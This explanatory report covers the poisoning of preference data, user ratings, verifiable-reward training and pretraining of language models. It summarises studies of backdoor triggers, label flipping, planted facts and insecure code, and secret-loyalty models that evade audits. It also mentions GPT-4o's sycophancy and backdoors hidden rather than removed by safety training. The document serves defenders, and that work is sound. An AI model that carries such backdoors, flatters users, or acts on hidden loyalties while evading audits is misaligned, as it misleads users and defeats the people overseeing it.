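Much of the range comes from what the researchers measured. A reward model learns directly from the comparisons, so poisoning 0.5 per cent of them was enough to corrupt it. During reinforcement learning the attacker can no longer judge any answers, and the language model has to produce a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger before a corrupted score can reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr suspect that reinforcement learning also resists poisoning because it tolerates ordinary disagreement between annotators. DPO has no such intermediate stage, which may be why choosing influential comparisons helped the attacker so much with DPO, while choosing the most harmful ones made little difference to Rando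 and Tramèr's reward model.

Choosing the most influential comparisons requires the whole dataset and a clean copy of the model, and an annotator has neither. A copy of a different model may not be good enough, because the influential comparisons for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for two other models. The 0.5 per cent figure for DPO therefore applies to an insider or a supplier, and 4 per cent is a better guide to what an annotator would need.

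Not all the percentages are thresholds. Baumgärtner and colleagues and Fu and colleagues picked their main rates in advance, so an attacker might succeed with less. (Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more is a question for training on users' ratings.)

Rando and Tramèr call poisoning 5 per cent of the comparisons probably impractical, but that depends on the size of the workforce. If 40 annotators do equal amounts of work, two of them supply 5 per cent of the comparisons. In Rando and Tramèr's dataset, that would be about 2,100 comparisons, or 35 hours of work between them at a minute per comparison.

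In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the same annotator writes the prompt and judges the answers. They point out that a project could give these jobs to different people. This would cost little and make the attack much harder. If 5 per cent of annotators are hostile and the software pairs writers and judges at random, a hostile judge gets a hostile writer's prompt in only 0.25 per cent of comparisons. That is about 106 of the 42,500, half the smallest number they tested.

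### Skewed guidelines

An operator can skew preference data just by writing a biased guideline. If the guideline favours answers that avoid a subject and 90 per cent of annotators choose the evasive answer, the log-odds of the informative answer being preferred are −2.20. Taking the majority of three votes makes this worse, because the evasive answer then wins 97.2 per cent of comparisons and the log-odds fall to −3.55.

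Searches found no experiment that measured the effect of a deliberately skewed guideline. The nearest case is InstructGPT's excessive hedging, which its developers attributed partly to their labelling instructions, though they did not test this explanation.

An auditor should read every version of the guideline and the operator's answers to annotators' questions, since an answer in a chat room can change labels as much as the written text can. Ideally, the auditor gets copies from the annotators as well as the operator. The auditor can also pick 50 comparisons from each sensitive subject and have people outside the project judge them, knowing only the model's stated purpose. If the annotators chose the informative answer in 5 of the 50 and the outsiders chose it in 42, the operator should explain the difference. There may be a good reason, for example if a medical company wants its chatbot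 to refer patients to a doctor.

### Platforms that alter the data

A company may collect its preference data carefully and then send it to someone else's platform for training. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) presents an attack by such a platform. The platform runs a classifier over the customer's data, finds the comparisons on a subject the attacker cares about, and swaps the chosen and rejected answers. It doesn't alter data on other subjects, so it looks legitimate to most customers. An attacker could also add this step to a copy of an open-source training library.

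They tested it on 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which involved hate speech. After the platform swapped all of those, one small reward model's accuracy fell from 65.7 to 59.1 per cent, and another's fell from 66.7 to 63.4. Swapping only a quarter of the hate-speech comparisons lowered accuracy by two points in the first model and one in the second, which a customer could easily mistake for normal variation. They then tuned three small language models against the corrupted reward models, and the answers generally scored worse on the reward model trained on honest data.

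The evidence is limited. The platform altered up to 25 per cent of the whole dataset, far more than in most of the other experiments, no language model had more than 762 million parameters, and no people judged the answers. But a platform has access to every comparison on a subject, so the example of 80 flips in 100 comparisons is realistic for a platform, though rarely for an annotator.

A customer can compare a checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) before and after upload to detect changes in storage, but this would not reveal a platform that alters the data after checking it. A better test is to hold back some comparisons on each sensitive subject and run the returned reward model on them. If the model would normally pick the annotators' choice 66 per cent of the time, it should do so only about 34 per cent of the time on a subject whose labels the platform has reversed.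 A sample of 100 held-back comparisons would show that gap clearly, while a test of overall accuracy would mostly miss it. Nobody has tested this check against a dishonest platform, and a customer who gets back only the finished chatbot would have to examine its answers instead.

### Filtering out suspicious comparisons

A filter looks for comparisons that differ from the rest. Baumgärtner and colleagues found filtering ineffective because their planted answers, which a language model wrote by slightly revising the originals, were so similar to honest ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three filters that had worked on images, with 5 per cent of the data poisoned.

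One defence looked for poisoned comparisons that stand apart in the model's internal representations, and another looked for clusters in how the comparisons push the model during training. Neither separated the poisoned comparisons from the clean ones. The third removed the 10 per cent of comparisons with the highest loss, on the theory that flipped labels contradict the rest of what the model has learned, but it missed most of the poisoned ones. Honest disagreement also produces a high loss, and a model that has learned the trigger predicts the poisoned comparisons easily, so their loss is low. Removing the comparisons with the lowest loss caught about 60 per cent of the poisoned ones an attacker had chosen by influence, but did poorly against those chosen at random.

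*SAFER* (2025) proposes inspecting what a reward model responds to in each comparison. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret, to look for comparisons that activate safety-related features. This could help a person decide which comparisons to read. *SAFER* also cites an attack that flipped only 0.3 per cent of labels and got past conventional defences, so any new filter needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works.

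Another approach is to keep the attacker's data out of later training stages. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that using separate data for the reward model and the language model made their attack less effective. Rando and Tramèr assume that the same prompts appear in both stages. With new prompts, the trigger would not appear during reinforcement learning, though they did not test this. Collecting separate data costs more, but it doesn't require anyone to identify the poisoned data.

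A training method called GRPO can replace preference labels with a program that checks each answer against a rule, such as whether a calculation is correct. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this as essentially robust to poisoned preference data, because outsiders supply no labels. The method works only where a program can check whether an answer is good, and it does not protect against a harmful operator, because the operator writes the rule.

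### Training methods that tolerate false labels

Some researchers change the training objective so that false labels do less damage. Fu and colleagues compared several versions of preference tuning on one model. Their attack lowered the targeted scores by an average of 30.0 points with ordinary DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, a version designed for noisy labels. IPO, another version, had the smallest drop, at 22.7 points, but the model's behaviour without the trigger also changed more. Methods designed for random labelling mistakes seem to give little protection against deliberate ones.

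*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence against deliberate flips. If a model already gives the honest choice a 90 per cent probability, an honest comparison pushes it further towards that choice with a strength of 0.1. A flipped comparison pushes it the other way with a strength of 0.9. Because the pushes are in opposite directions, the difference between them is 1, and it stays 1 whatever the model has learned so far. This difference is then multiplied by β, a training setting, and by how far apart the two answers are in the model's numerical representation. The result holds exactly only for a simple class of models.

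Before training starts, the team can therefore calculate how much damage each flip could do without knowing which labels are false. One version of the defence removes the *K* comparisons whose flips could do the most damage, where *K* is the largest number of flips the team thinks an attacker could make. Another keeps them but reduces their weight.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30 per cent of the labels flipped, measuring how far each trained model was from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the highest-damage comparisons, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO and 0.018 for the version that removes comparisons. But this attacker flipped the same comparisons that the defence removes, so the result is close to a best case for the defence. Against an attacker steering toward a chosen target, removal did only 9 per cent better than a simple penalty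 for moving away from the starting model.

The defence also throws away honest comparisons, so when few labels are false it could do more harm than the attack. On three datasets it beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20 to 30 per cent of labels. But in most of the poisoning experiments 5 per cent or less was enough for the attack to work, so a team that expects an attack of that size might be better off without the defence. Safe and harmful answers can be very different, so honest safety judgements could be among the first comparisons the defence removes. The experiments with more complex models are small and preliminary.

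### Auditing annotators and tracing influence

Auditing each annotator does not require a new training method, but none of the poisoning experiments included it, and Rando and Tramèr explicitly assumed that nobody checks for hostile labels. Auditing is difficult because honest annotators also disagree about answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists difficult judgements, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between annotators as sources of noise. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time.

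Suppose a specialist judges 1,000 comparisons, 100 of them on one subject, and flips 80 of those 100. If colleagues independently judge the same comparisons, the specialist's overall agreement with them falls from 73 per cent to 69. The team would need second judgements on about 580 comparisons to tell that drop from chance. On the subject itself, agreement falls to 36 per cent, so second judgements on 20 comparisons would be enough to make the difference obvious.

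A team might investigate anyone who agrees with colleagues on nine or fewer of 20 comparisons in a subject. That rule would catch this specialist 85 per cent of the time and flag an honest annotator 0.7 per cent of the time. With 40 annotators and 20 subjects, 800 checks would produce about six false alarms, so a flag should lead to more second judgements before anyone accuses the annotator. The checks would also take 16,000 extra judgements, which is a good reason to limit them to the few subjects an attacker would care about. The colleagues have to be honest and judge without seeing the specialist's choices.

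In influence tracing, software estimates which training comparisons did most to make a bad answer likely, and the team looks up who judged them. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a related calculation to help their attacker choose comparisons, and a defender could run it too. If a chatbot starts praising one company, the team could trace 50 such answers, list the 200 most influential comparisons, and check whether a few annotators or one supplier account for most of them. Searches found no test of this method against poisoned preference data, and it may fail as the clustering filter did, since both rely on similar measurements.

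Tracing requires a record of who wrote each prompt, who judged it, when, and under which version of the guideline. Projects often discard this information when they merge labels, and public datasets may never include it. Tracing also has to start from a bad answer, and a backdoor will not produce one until someone finds the trigger.

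## Accepting thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users

An operator hires its annotators, writes their guideline and can check their work, but it knows almost nothing about the users who rate its chatbot's answers. Suppose the forum team adds a chatbot that answers members' questions, puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and plans to train on the 10,000 ratings it collects each month. Any member can then both write a prompt and rate the answer, two jobs that Rando and Tramèr suggest giving to different annotators.

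### From a click to a training example

The software stores each prompt, the chatbot's answer and the user's rating. This record holds less information than a comparison of answers, because it contains only one. From a thumbs-down, the team can't tell what the user wanted instead, or whether the user disliked the facts or the tone.

Developers can turn the ratings into one of several reward signals for reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Other signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the company's published principles, so the influence of users' ratings depends on how much weight developers give them. Developers can also train directly on the ratings, without turning them into a reward signal.

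### How a model learns from one rating

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed what has become a popular way of training directly on single ratings. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. For every rated answer, the software reduces this loss:

loss = 1 − σ(±β × (r − z))

The sign is plus after a thumbs-up and minus after a thumbs-down. The score *r* is ln(the answer's probability under the tuned model ÷ its probability under the starting model), which is DPO's score without the factor β. The reference point *z* is the average of *r* over the answers the tuned model would give. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly it levels off.

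After a thumbs-up, training therefore pushes up the answer's probability, and by a larger factor than that of the model's typical answers. At the start, the tuned and starting models are identical, so *r* and *z* are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. If β is 0.1 and *z* stays at 0, the loss falls to 0.27 when *r* reaches 10 and to 0.007 when *r* reaches 50. For a 100-word answer, *r* reaches 50 if each word becomes about 1.65 times as likely.

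The loss flattens as *r* moves away from *z* in either direction. At a distance of 50, the example pulls on the model about 38 times more weakly than at the start. A mistaken thumbs-up can end up that far away if the rest of the training has pushed strongly against the answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this is often a benefit because real feedback contains many mistakes, but they warn that the model may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. The flattening should also weaken some hostile ratings, but it gives little protection on a subject that nobody else has rated, because *r* stays close to *z* and each planted rating pulls at almost full strength.

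KTO also handles disagreement differently from DPO. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the starting model gives B twice as often. With β set to 1, the best solution under DPO still gives B more often than A, by a ratio of 4 to 3. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update makes A more likely relative to B if it weights good and bad ratings equally. This is reassuring when honest raters outnumber hostile ones on a question, but an attacker can ask questions that nobody else asks and so avoid being outvoted.

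Ratings are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons, and training on them doesn't seem to reduce model quality much. KTO, which trains on ratings, matched or beat DPO, which trains on comparisons, on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72 per cent.

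Giving more weight to the rarer kind of rating, as Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, can increase an attacker's influence. With ten thumbs-downs for every thumbs-up, each thumbs-up would count 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down. Suppose a team has 10,000 thumbs-downs and 1,000 thumbs-ups, and 100 of the thumbs-ups came from an attacker. If each thumbs-up counts ten times, the attacker's ratings are 0.9 per cent of the total number but 5 per cent of the total weight. Nobody has tested how much this helps an attacker, but an auditor should ask for the weights as well as the counts.

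### An attacker who only prompts and rates

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker with the same access as any other user. The attacker wants the chatbot to give everyone a false or unsafe answer but cannot write its answers directly, so the attacker's prompt supplies an ordinary answer and a planted one and asks the model to choose between them at random. The attacker clicks thumbs-up on the planted answer and thumbs-down on the ordinary one. Each record therefore contains a real model answer and a real user rating.

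Of the two 7-billion-parameter models the researchers tried, Qwen gave the planted answer 47 per cent of the time and Zephyr 68 per cent. They then used KTO to train Zephyr on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them from the attacker. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for ordinary users' feedback.

Two tests measured the effect. In the multiple-choice test, the model saw a question with one planted and one ordinary answer, and the model counted as poisoned if it gave the planted answer a higher probability. In the free-text test, the model answered an open question, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the planted claim had influenced the answer.

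| What the attacker planted | Multiple choice before | Multiple choice after | Free text after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65% | Mostly no effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Mostly no effect |
| Insecure code | 0–3% | 53% | 60% |
| Facts about an invented animal, trained with DPO | 5% | 11% | 5% |

The score for the invented animal was 65 per cent when the attacker added the question that later users would ask, and 51 per cent without it. An attacker who could write the training answers directly reached 97 per cent. At least on this test, an attacker who could not write the answers still achieved most of the effect.

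The multiple-choice test is easier for the attacker than an open question, because a model can rank the planted statement above a single alternative and still almost never produce it when thousands of other answers are possible. When Hilel and colleagues asked openly about the animal or the news, the model gave its usual answers, even when up to 2,000 of the 5,000 training ratings were planted. In a preliminary run with 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000, planted claims appeared in 16 per cent of answers, but an attacker would struggle to supply half of all the ratings for a busy product.

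The attack worked much better for insecure code in free text. The attacker wanted programs that skip a security check on web connections, and 60 per cent of the model's solutions did so. Hilel and colleagues suggest that feedback moves a model more easily toward something it already knows how to do than toward a new fact. This fits how ratings work, since users can only reward answers the model gives. The result is also more worrying because a programmer may run the code without noticing that the check is missing.

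The 2025 version of the paper reports the 53 per cent multiple-choice result for 2,000 planted ratings out of 5,000, but the revised version reports it for 200 out of 2,000. Because the number of planted ratings differs tenfold, 200 is not a reliable threshold for code.

The effect under DPO was small, at 11 per cent compared with 51 per cent under KTO, and it is unclear from the wording whether 11 per cent is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model. Hilel and colleagues nevertheless call the two effects comparable, and the abstract of the revised *LLM Hypnosis* concludes that the vulnerability does not depend on the training method. It is safer to conclude that switching to DPO reduced the effect in one experiment without clearly removing it.

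### What the experiment says about commercial chatbots

Users' ratings alone can change how a model behaves in other conversations. In the experiment, ratings of answers that the model had been instructed to give also changed its answers to ordinary questions, which a developer might reasonably not have expected. The change was hard to detect with a standard test, because accuracy on a short general-knowledge benchmark stayed at about 60 per cent in the tests on facts and news.

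The experiment doesn't show that a user could do this to ChatGPT or a similar product. Zephyr is small and weak by current standards, and its 34 per cent baseline on false financial news suggests that it was partly guessing. Stronger models also followed the attacker's prompts, but that shows only that an attacker could collect the ratings. Hilel and colleagues contacted major providers about the problem, but say they could not evaluate the safeguards of commercial systems.

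The simulated ordinary users may also have made the attack look easier. Zephyr's developers had already trained it on UltraFeedback, so the researchers expected the 1,800 ordinary examples to have little effect. Fresh ratings from real users would change the model in more ways, and some might cover the same subject as the planted ones. But a real product collects feedback on so many subjects that few ratings are likely to contradict a claim about an obscure animal.

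Training can also dilute the effect. With several reward signals, a user signal that favours the planted answer is weighed against signals for accuracy and safety. Reinforcement learning may make the attack harder too, as it did in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. A company that trains directly on clicks has neither protection.

### Does the number or the share of planted ratings matter?

An attacker who needed 10 per cent of a large company's ratings would have to supply a very large number. Hilel and colleagues therefore varied the numbers of planted and ordinary examples separately, using the false financial news. They repeated training 60 times for each of four news stories at every setting. With 2,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 planted ones raised the multiple-choice score from 27 to 85 per cent. With 10,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 planted ones raised it from 32 to 73 per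 cent.

The planted share fell from 33 to 9 per cent between those two cases, and the increase caused by the attack fell from 58 points to 41. If the effect were proportional to the share, it would have fallen to 16. So the number of planted ratings mattered more than their share, but adding ordinary examples still weakened the attack a little. Hilel and colleagues suggest that the planted ratings all push the model in one direction, while unrelated ratings push it in directions that neither help nor oppose the attack.

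The revised version also reports the 73 per cent figure for a ratio of 1 to 100, which would mean only 100 planted ratings among 10,000. The 2025 version reports it for 1,000 planted ratings, as described here. The revised version reports that the effect became statistically significant at 100, but a significant effect can be much smaller than the one the 73 per cent figure describes.

Stronger evidence that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples comes from a different kind of attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The training text included documents meant to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more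 than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

The pattern also held for later training. The researchers tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on examples in which a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The attack's success rate depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and it changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly when they tuned it through OpenAI's public service.

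This finding only partly applies to user ratings. A false claim planted about the stock market isn't limited to prompts containing a trigger, so honest users may ask about the same subject and reject the false answer. The attackers in those experiments also wrote the text the model learned from, whereas a user has to get the model to write it. In Hilel and colleagues' free-text tests, a few hundred ratings were enough for insecure code, but thousands had almost no effect on invented facts. The number of ratings an attacker needs therefore probably depends on the target.

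Fu and colleagues found a link between the poisoned share and the attack's effect, but this doesn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters, because in a dataset of fixed size the two rise together. Clean training after an attack can weaken it, as the researchers saw when they taught a model to switch languages after a trigger and then continued training on clean text. Monthly retraining on honest ratings might also weaken a planted answer, unless the attacker keeps submitting ratings.

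Since the number seems to matter more than the share, the forum team should cap ratings at a fixed number, as it does for posts.

### Harmful prompts without any ratings

Some attackers may be able to steer a model without using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, tested an attack in which users supply only prompts, which the developers then use in reinforcement learning. The model writes the answers and an automatic reward model scores them. The attacker looks for prompts that mention a chosen name and lead the model to write toxic answers that the reward model still scores highly. Training then strengthens the link between the name and toxic answers.

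They poisoned 40 of 4,000 prompts (1 per cent), four from each of ten imagined malicious users. Afterwards, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had an average toxicity score of 0.078 on prompts without the name and 0.254 on prompts with it. The unattacked model scored 0.079 without the name and 0.074 with it. A simpler way of choosing the prompts produced a much smaller gap, 0.109 against 0.138.

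The 227 per cent increase is the best case, and it starts from a low score. With the same method at rates of 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, the increase was between 36 and 79 per cent. Neither the share nor the number of prompts easily explains why the attack worked best at the lowest rate, and chance may account for some of it. On the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, random prompts containing the name raised toxicity about as much as the crafted ones in one of the two datasets.

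In part of the study, Chen and colleagues also used simple scoring models, one that detects toxic sentences and one that judges whether text is positive or negative. A reward model trained on detailed preference data may be harder to manipulate. Still, rules that check only ratings won't stop the attack, so a team that trains on users' prompts also needs rules for which prompts to accept.

### The GPT-4o rollback

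The best-documented case of user feedback changing a commercial chatbot is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model sycophantic, apparently by accident. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and monitored it over the weekend. By Sunday the company saw that the model was behaving badly and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

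Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Ratings influenced the decision to release the model as well as its training. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new version to a small group of users and compares measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The group liked this version. Other tests of its behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests that could influence a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users were positive. Whether people like a model is a poor test of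 whether it has become too eager to please them.

In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, said that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A cautious team could act on both views by using thumbs-downs to find answers for people to examine, without rewarding the model for thumbs-ups. The model would learn more slowly, but a hostile user could waste the reviewers' time without directly training it.

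### Users who set out to mislead a system

Spam filters provide a clearer example of deliberate abuse. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that advanced spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. He described at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. A "not spam" report is much like a thumbs-up, since both come from unknown users and supply a label that the system may learn from. These attempts show that organised groups will try to corrupt feedback, but not how far they succeeded.

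Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an often-cited but weaker example. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. But some of the worst messages came from users asking Tay to repeat text, and a chatbot that repeats an insult hasn't necessarily learned anything from it. The distinction between repeating and learning also matters for Hilel and colleagues' attack, where the repeated answer becomes dangerous only because someone trains on the rating.

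### Rules for accepting ratings

None of these studies tested a defence against hostile ratings. The rules below follow from how the attacks worked, and how much protection they give is unknown.

**The team should discard ratings where the prompt dictated the answer.** The software can flag any rated answer that largely repeats text from its prompt. This would catch planted facts, because the attacker has to put them in the prompt, but it would also flag a user who pasted in a draft and asked for corrections. To separate the two, someone can extract the underlying question from the flagged prompt, ask the model that question alone 20 times, and check whether it ever gives a similar answer. A model that gives such an answer one time in ten has an 88 per cent chance of giving it at least once in 20 tries. If it never does, the team should leave the rating out.

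Overlap in wording is a weaker test for code, because a prompt can ask for an unsafe option without containing the program, and most of the answer will then be new text. The team would have to look for instructions that tell the model which of several answers to give, and check all rated code for known security flaws, whatever the prompt contained. Users' prompts used in reinforcement learning need a similar check. Before training, the team can have the model answer them and read the answers that are both toxic and highly scored.

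**Cap the ratings from each account.** If an attacker needs 100 planted ratings and the team accepts five per account, the attacker needs 20 accounts. The same calculation for the numbers Hilel and colleagues tested gives:

| Planted ratings | Effect in their experiments | Accounts needed at five each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Statistically significant rise in false news, multiple choice | 20 |
| 200 | Invented animal from 5 to 65 per cent, multiple choice | 40 |
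| 1,000 | False news from 27 to 85 per cent, multiple choice | 200 |
| 5,000 | Planted claims in 16 per cent of free-text answers | 1,000 |

A determined group could easily get twenty accounts, so the cap mainly stops one person with one account. Like the cap on posts, it has to apply to all rounds of training combined. The attackers imagined by Chen and colleagues would have stayed under the cap with four prompts each, so the team training the model also needs to watch how many ratings each subject gets. If one in 10,000 ratings from honest members is about some subject, 100 ratings about it from 20 accounts in a month should prompt someone to read them. A person has to check because real news causes such spikes too.

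The cap also removes honest data. Suppose 1,000 members give three ratings each and 50 enthusiasts give 100 each. A cap of five ratings per member keeps 3,250 of the 8,000, so the team loses 59 per cent, all from the people who use the chatbot most. The team could raise the cap for members with a long record on the forum, though an attacker might then buy or steal old accounts. If the team weights rare ratings more heavily, the cap should apply to the total weight.

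The team can keep a set of ratings out of training and compare how well the old and new versions of the model agree with it. These ratings should come from people the team trusts, who judge answers to a random selection of members' questions. Ratings from the same buttons as the training data would contain the same bias. The team should also tell these raters to mark down flattery, since ordinary users may reward it.

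The set has to be fairly large. If agreement falls from 70 to 65 per cent, a sample of 2,000 is enough to clearly separate the fall from chance, but 500 is not. Even a large sample will show only broad changes like the one in GPT-4o. It probably won't include a question about an invented animal, so finding a narrow planted answer requires other tests on the finished model.

The team can release the new version in stages, to 1 per cent of members, then 10 per cent, then everyone, leaving time between stages for someone to read conversations. OpenAI's small test group didn't prevent its mistake, so the stages need measures other than ratings, and a named person with the authority to stop the release when those measures conflict with the ratings. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when its user tests look good. In some cases it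 also plans an earlier trial with users who volunteer to give feedback.

The team should keep the previous version ready to restore. Until the new version has passed every stage, the team should not use ratings of its answers in the next round of training, because the attacker could reward any planted answers it gives.

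## Testing a finished model for hidden steering

The checks on posts, annotators and ratings can all fail, and someone who buys a model or takes over a project may never have had the chance to apply them, which leaves only the finished model to test. Detecting steering is harder than judging a model's general quality, because a person who steers a model on purpose usually wants it to work normally almost everywhere.

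### Why average scores miss one bad subject

Suppose the forum team tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions, 20 on each of 50 subjects, and an honest version would get 80 per cent right. If somebody has steered the chatbot to get only 20 per cent right on one subject, a local election, its average falls to 78.8 per cent. Chance alone can move a score on 1,000 questions by about 2.5 points either way, so the drop could easily be due to chance. On the 20 election questions, however, the chatbot gets about 4 right instead of 16, which is easy to notice if anyone checks them separately. Hilel and colleagues' planted ratings also left a general-knowledge score unchanged.

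### Comparing the model with a vetted version

To know what score to expect on each subject, the team needs a model that nobody had the chance to steer. It can train the same starting model with the same settings, using only vetted data, such as randomly chosen examples that several people labelled independently. It then gives both models the same prompts, and judges score the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

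Suppose the team tests 40 subjects and counts evasive answers. If it flags any difference that would arise by chance one time in 20, it will probably flag about two subjects even if nobody has steered the model. A stricter threshold of one in 800 for each subject cuts the chance of any false alarm to about 5 per cent. At that threshold, a test with 200 prompts per subject would detect a rise in evasive answers from 10 to 30 per cent about 97 times in 100, but a test with 100 prompts would detect it only about 60 times in 100. The larger test needs 16,000 answers across the two models, so a language model would have to mark most of them, with people checking a sample.

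The vetted dataset will usually be smaller, so the baseline may be somewhat worse at everything. A gap of similar size on every subject is therefore not a sign of steering. The team can also train two baselines on different halves of the vetted data to see how much models differ without steering.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) shows how an audit without a baseline can mislead. The researchers trained open models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only in conversations with users who already held extreme views. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the smallest model showed the behaviour in 40 per cent of 20 conversations, but the same model had given loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent before this training. In a separate test of the 7-billion-parameter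 model, the researchers replaced the politician with four others. The behaviour appeared 18 per cent of the time for the real beneficiary and 4 to 8 per cent for the others. An auditor who has no clean version of a model can use this kind of swap instead.

A baseline built from the same starting model will share any steering that model already contained, so comparing the finished model with the baseline can only reveal steering that the team's own training added.

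### How many answers to read

If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random prompts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears once in 1,000 answers, a team needs 2,995 prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Dividing 3 by the rate gives a good estimate of the number needed, so a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers needs about 30,000 prompts. If the team reads 3,000 random answers and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000, at least for prompts like the ones it sampled.

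This assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad answer. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the team needs twice as many prompts. Reading 3,000 answers at a minute each takes 50 hours, so the team might have a language model read them first. If that model wrongly flags 2 per cent of good answers, people will have about 60 false alarms to read, which takes an hour. However, they won't see any bad answers that the model misses.

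Sampling by subject helps when the steered subject is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of prompts are about the election and the chatbot slants 10 per cent of its answers to them, so one answer in 1,000 is slanted. A team needs about 3,000 random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a slanted answer, but only 29 if every prompt is about the election. If the team doesn't know which subject to suspect and tries 29 prompts on each of 100 subjects, it needs 2,900, almost as many as with random sampling. But if only one prompt in 10,000 were about the election, random sampling would take about 300,000 prompts, while sampling by subject would still take 2,900, provided the election was one of the 100 subjects.

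### Finding and removing backdoors

For a backdoor, *p* is zero on every prompt without the trigger, so no number of ordinary prompts will reveal it. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. If it is three particular words in a row from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 32 years.

Triggers can also be conditions, as in Lamerton and Roger's models, which misbehaved in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the condition. An auditor who tried the right combination of beneficiary and condition would probably see the misbehaviour within three conversations. But testing 50 possible beneficiaries with 50 possible conditions, at 20 conversations for each pair, would take 50,000 conversations.

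Two papers from 2026 show that backdoors can enter at stages a team might have thought safe. One such stage is training with automatically checked rewards, such as GRPO, which needs no preference labels. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added about 200 poisoned problems to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 without changing the checking program. When the trigger was present, the resulting models gave harmful answers 61 to 76 per cent of the time, against 11 to 26 per cent for models trained without the poisoned problems. Scores on the tasks the models were meant to learn differed by at most 1.4 points. This kind of training therefore prevents annotators from planting a backdoor through preference labels, but whoever supplies the problems can still plant one.

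The other stage is pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. With the more effective kind of trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.0 per cent of prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7 per cent after the last. A model a seventh of its size did so on 13.1 per cent. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned counterpart. Comparing a model with a vetted version built from the same poisoned starting model would not reveal the backdoor, since both would have it.

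The more effective trigger was ordinary text that would appear naturally in the targeted organisation's requests. That makes it dangerous, but it also means an auditor might set off the backdoor by testing the model on a sample of those real requests, whereas a standard set of test prompts would not. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. This works without knowing the trigger, but only where the harm takes the form of a command.

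Removing a backdoor is easiest when the defender knows the trigger and can retrain the model to ignore it. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues tested this defence on triggers that differ from prompt to prompt, planted by poisoning a few per cent of the preference data. Even after the defender found 1,000 of these triggers and retrained on them, the backdoor survived far better than one with a single fixed phrase. Ordinary safety training before or after the attack removed neither kind. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which training a model against its own bad behaviour could hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

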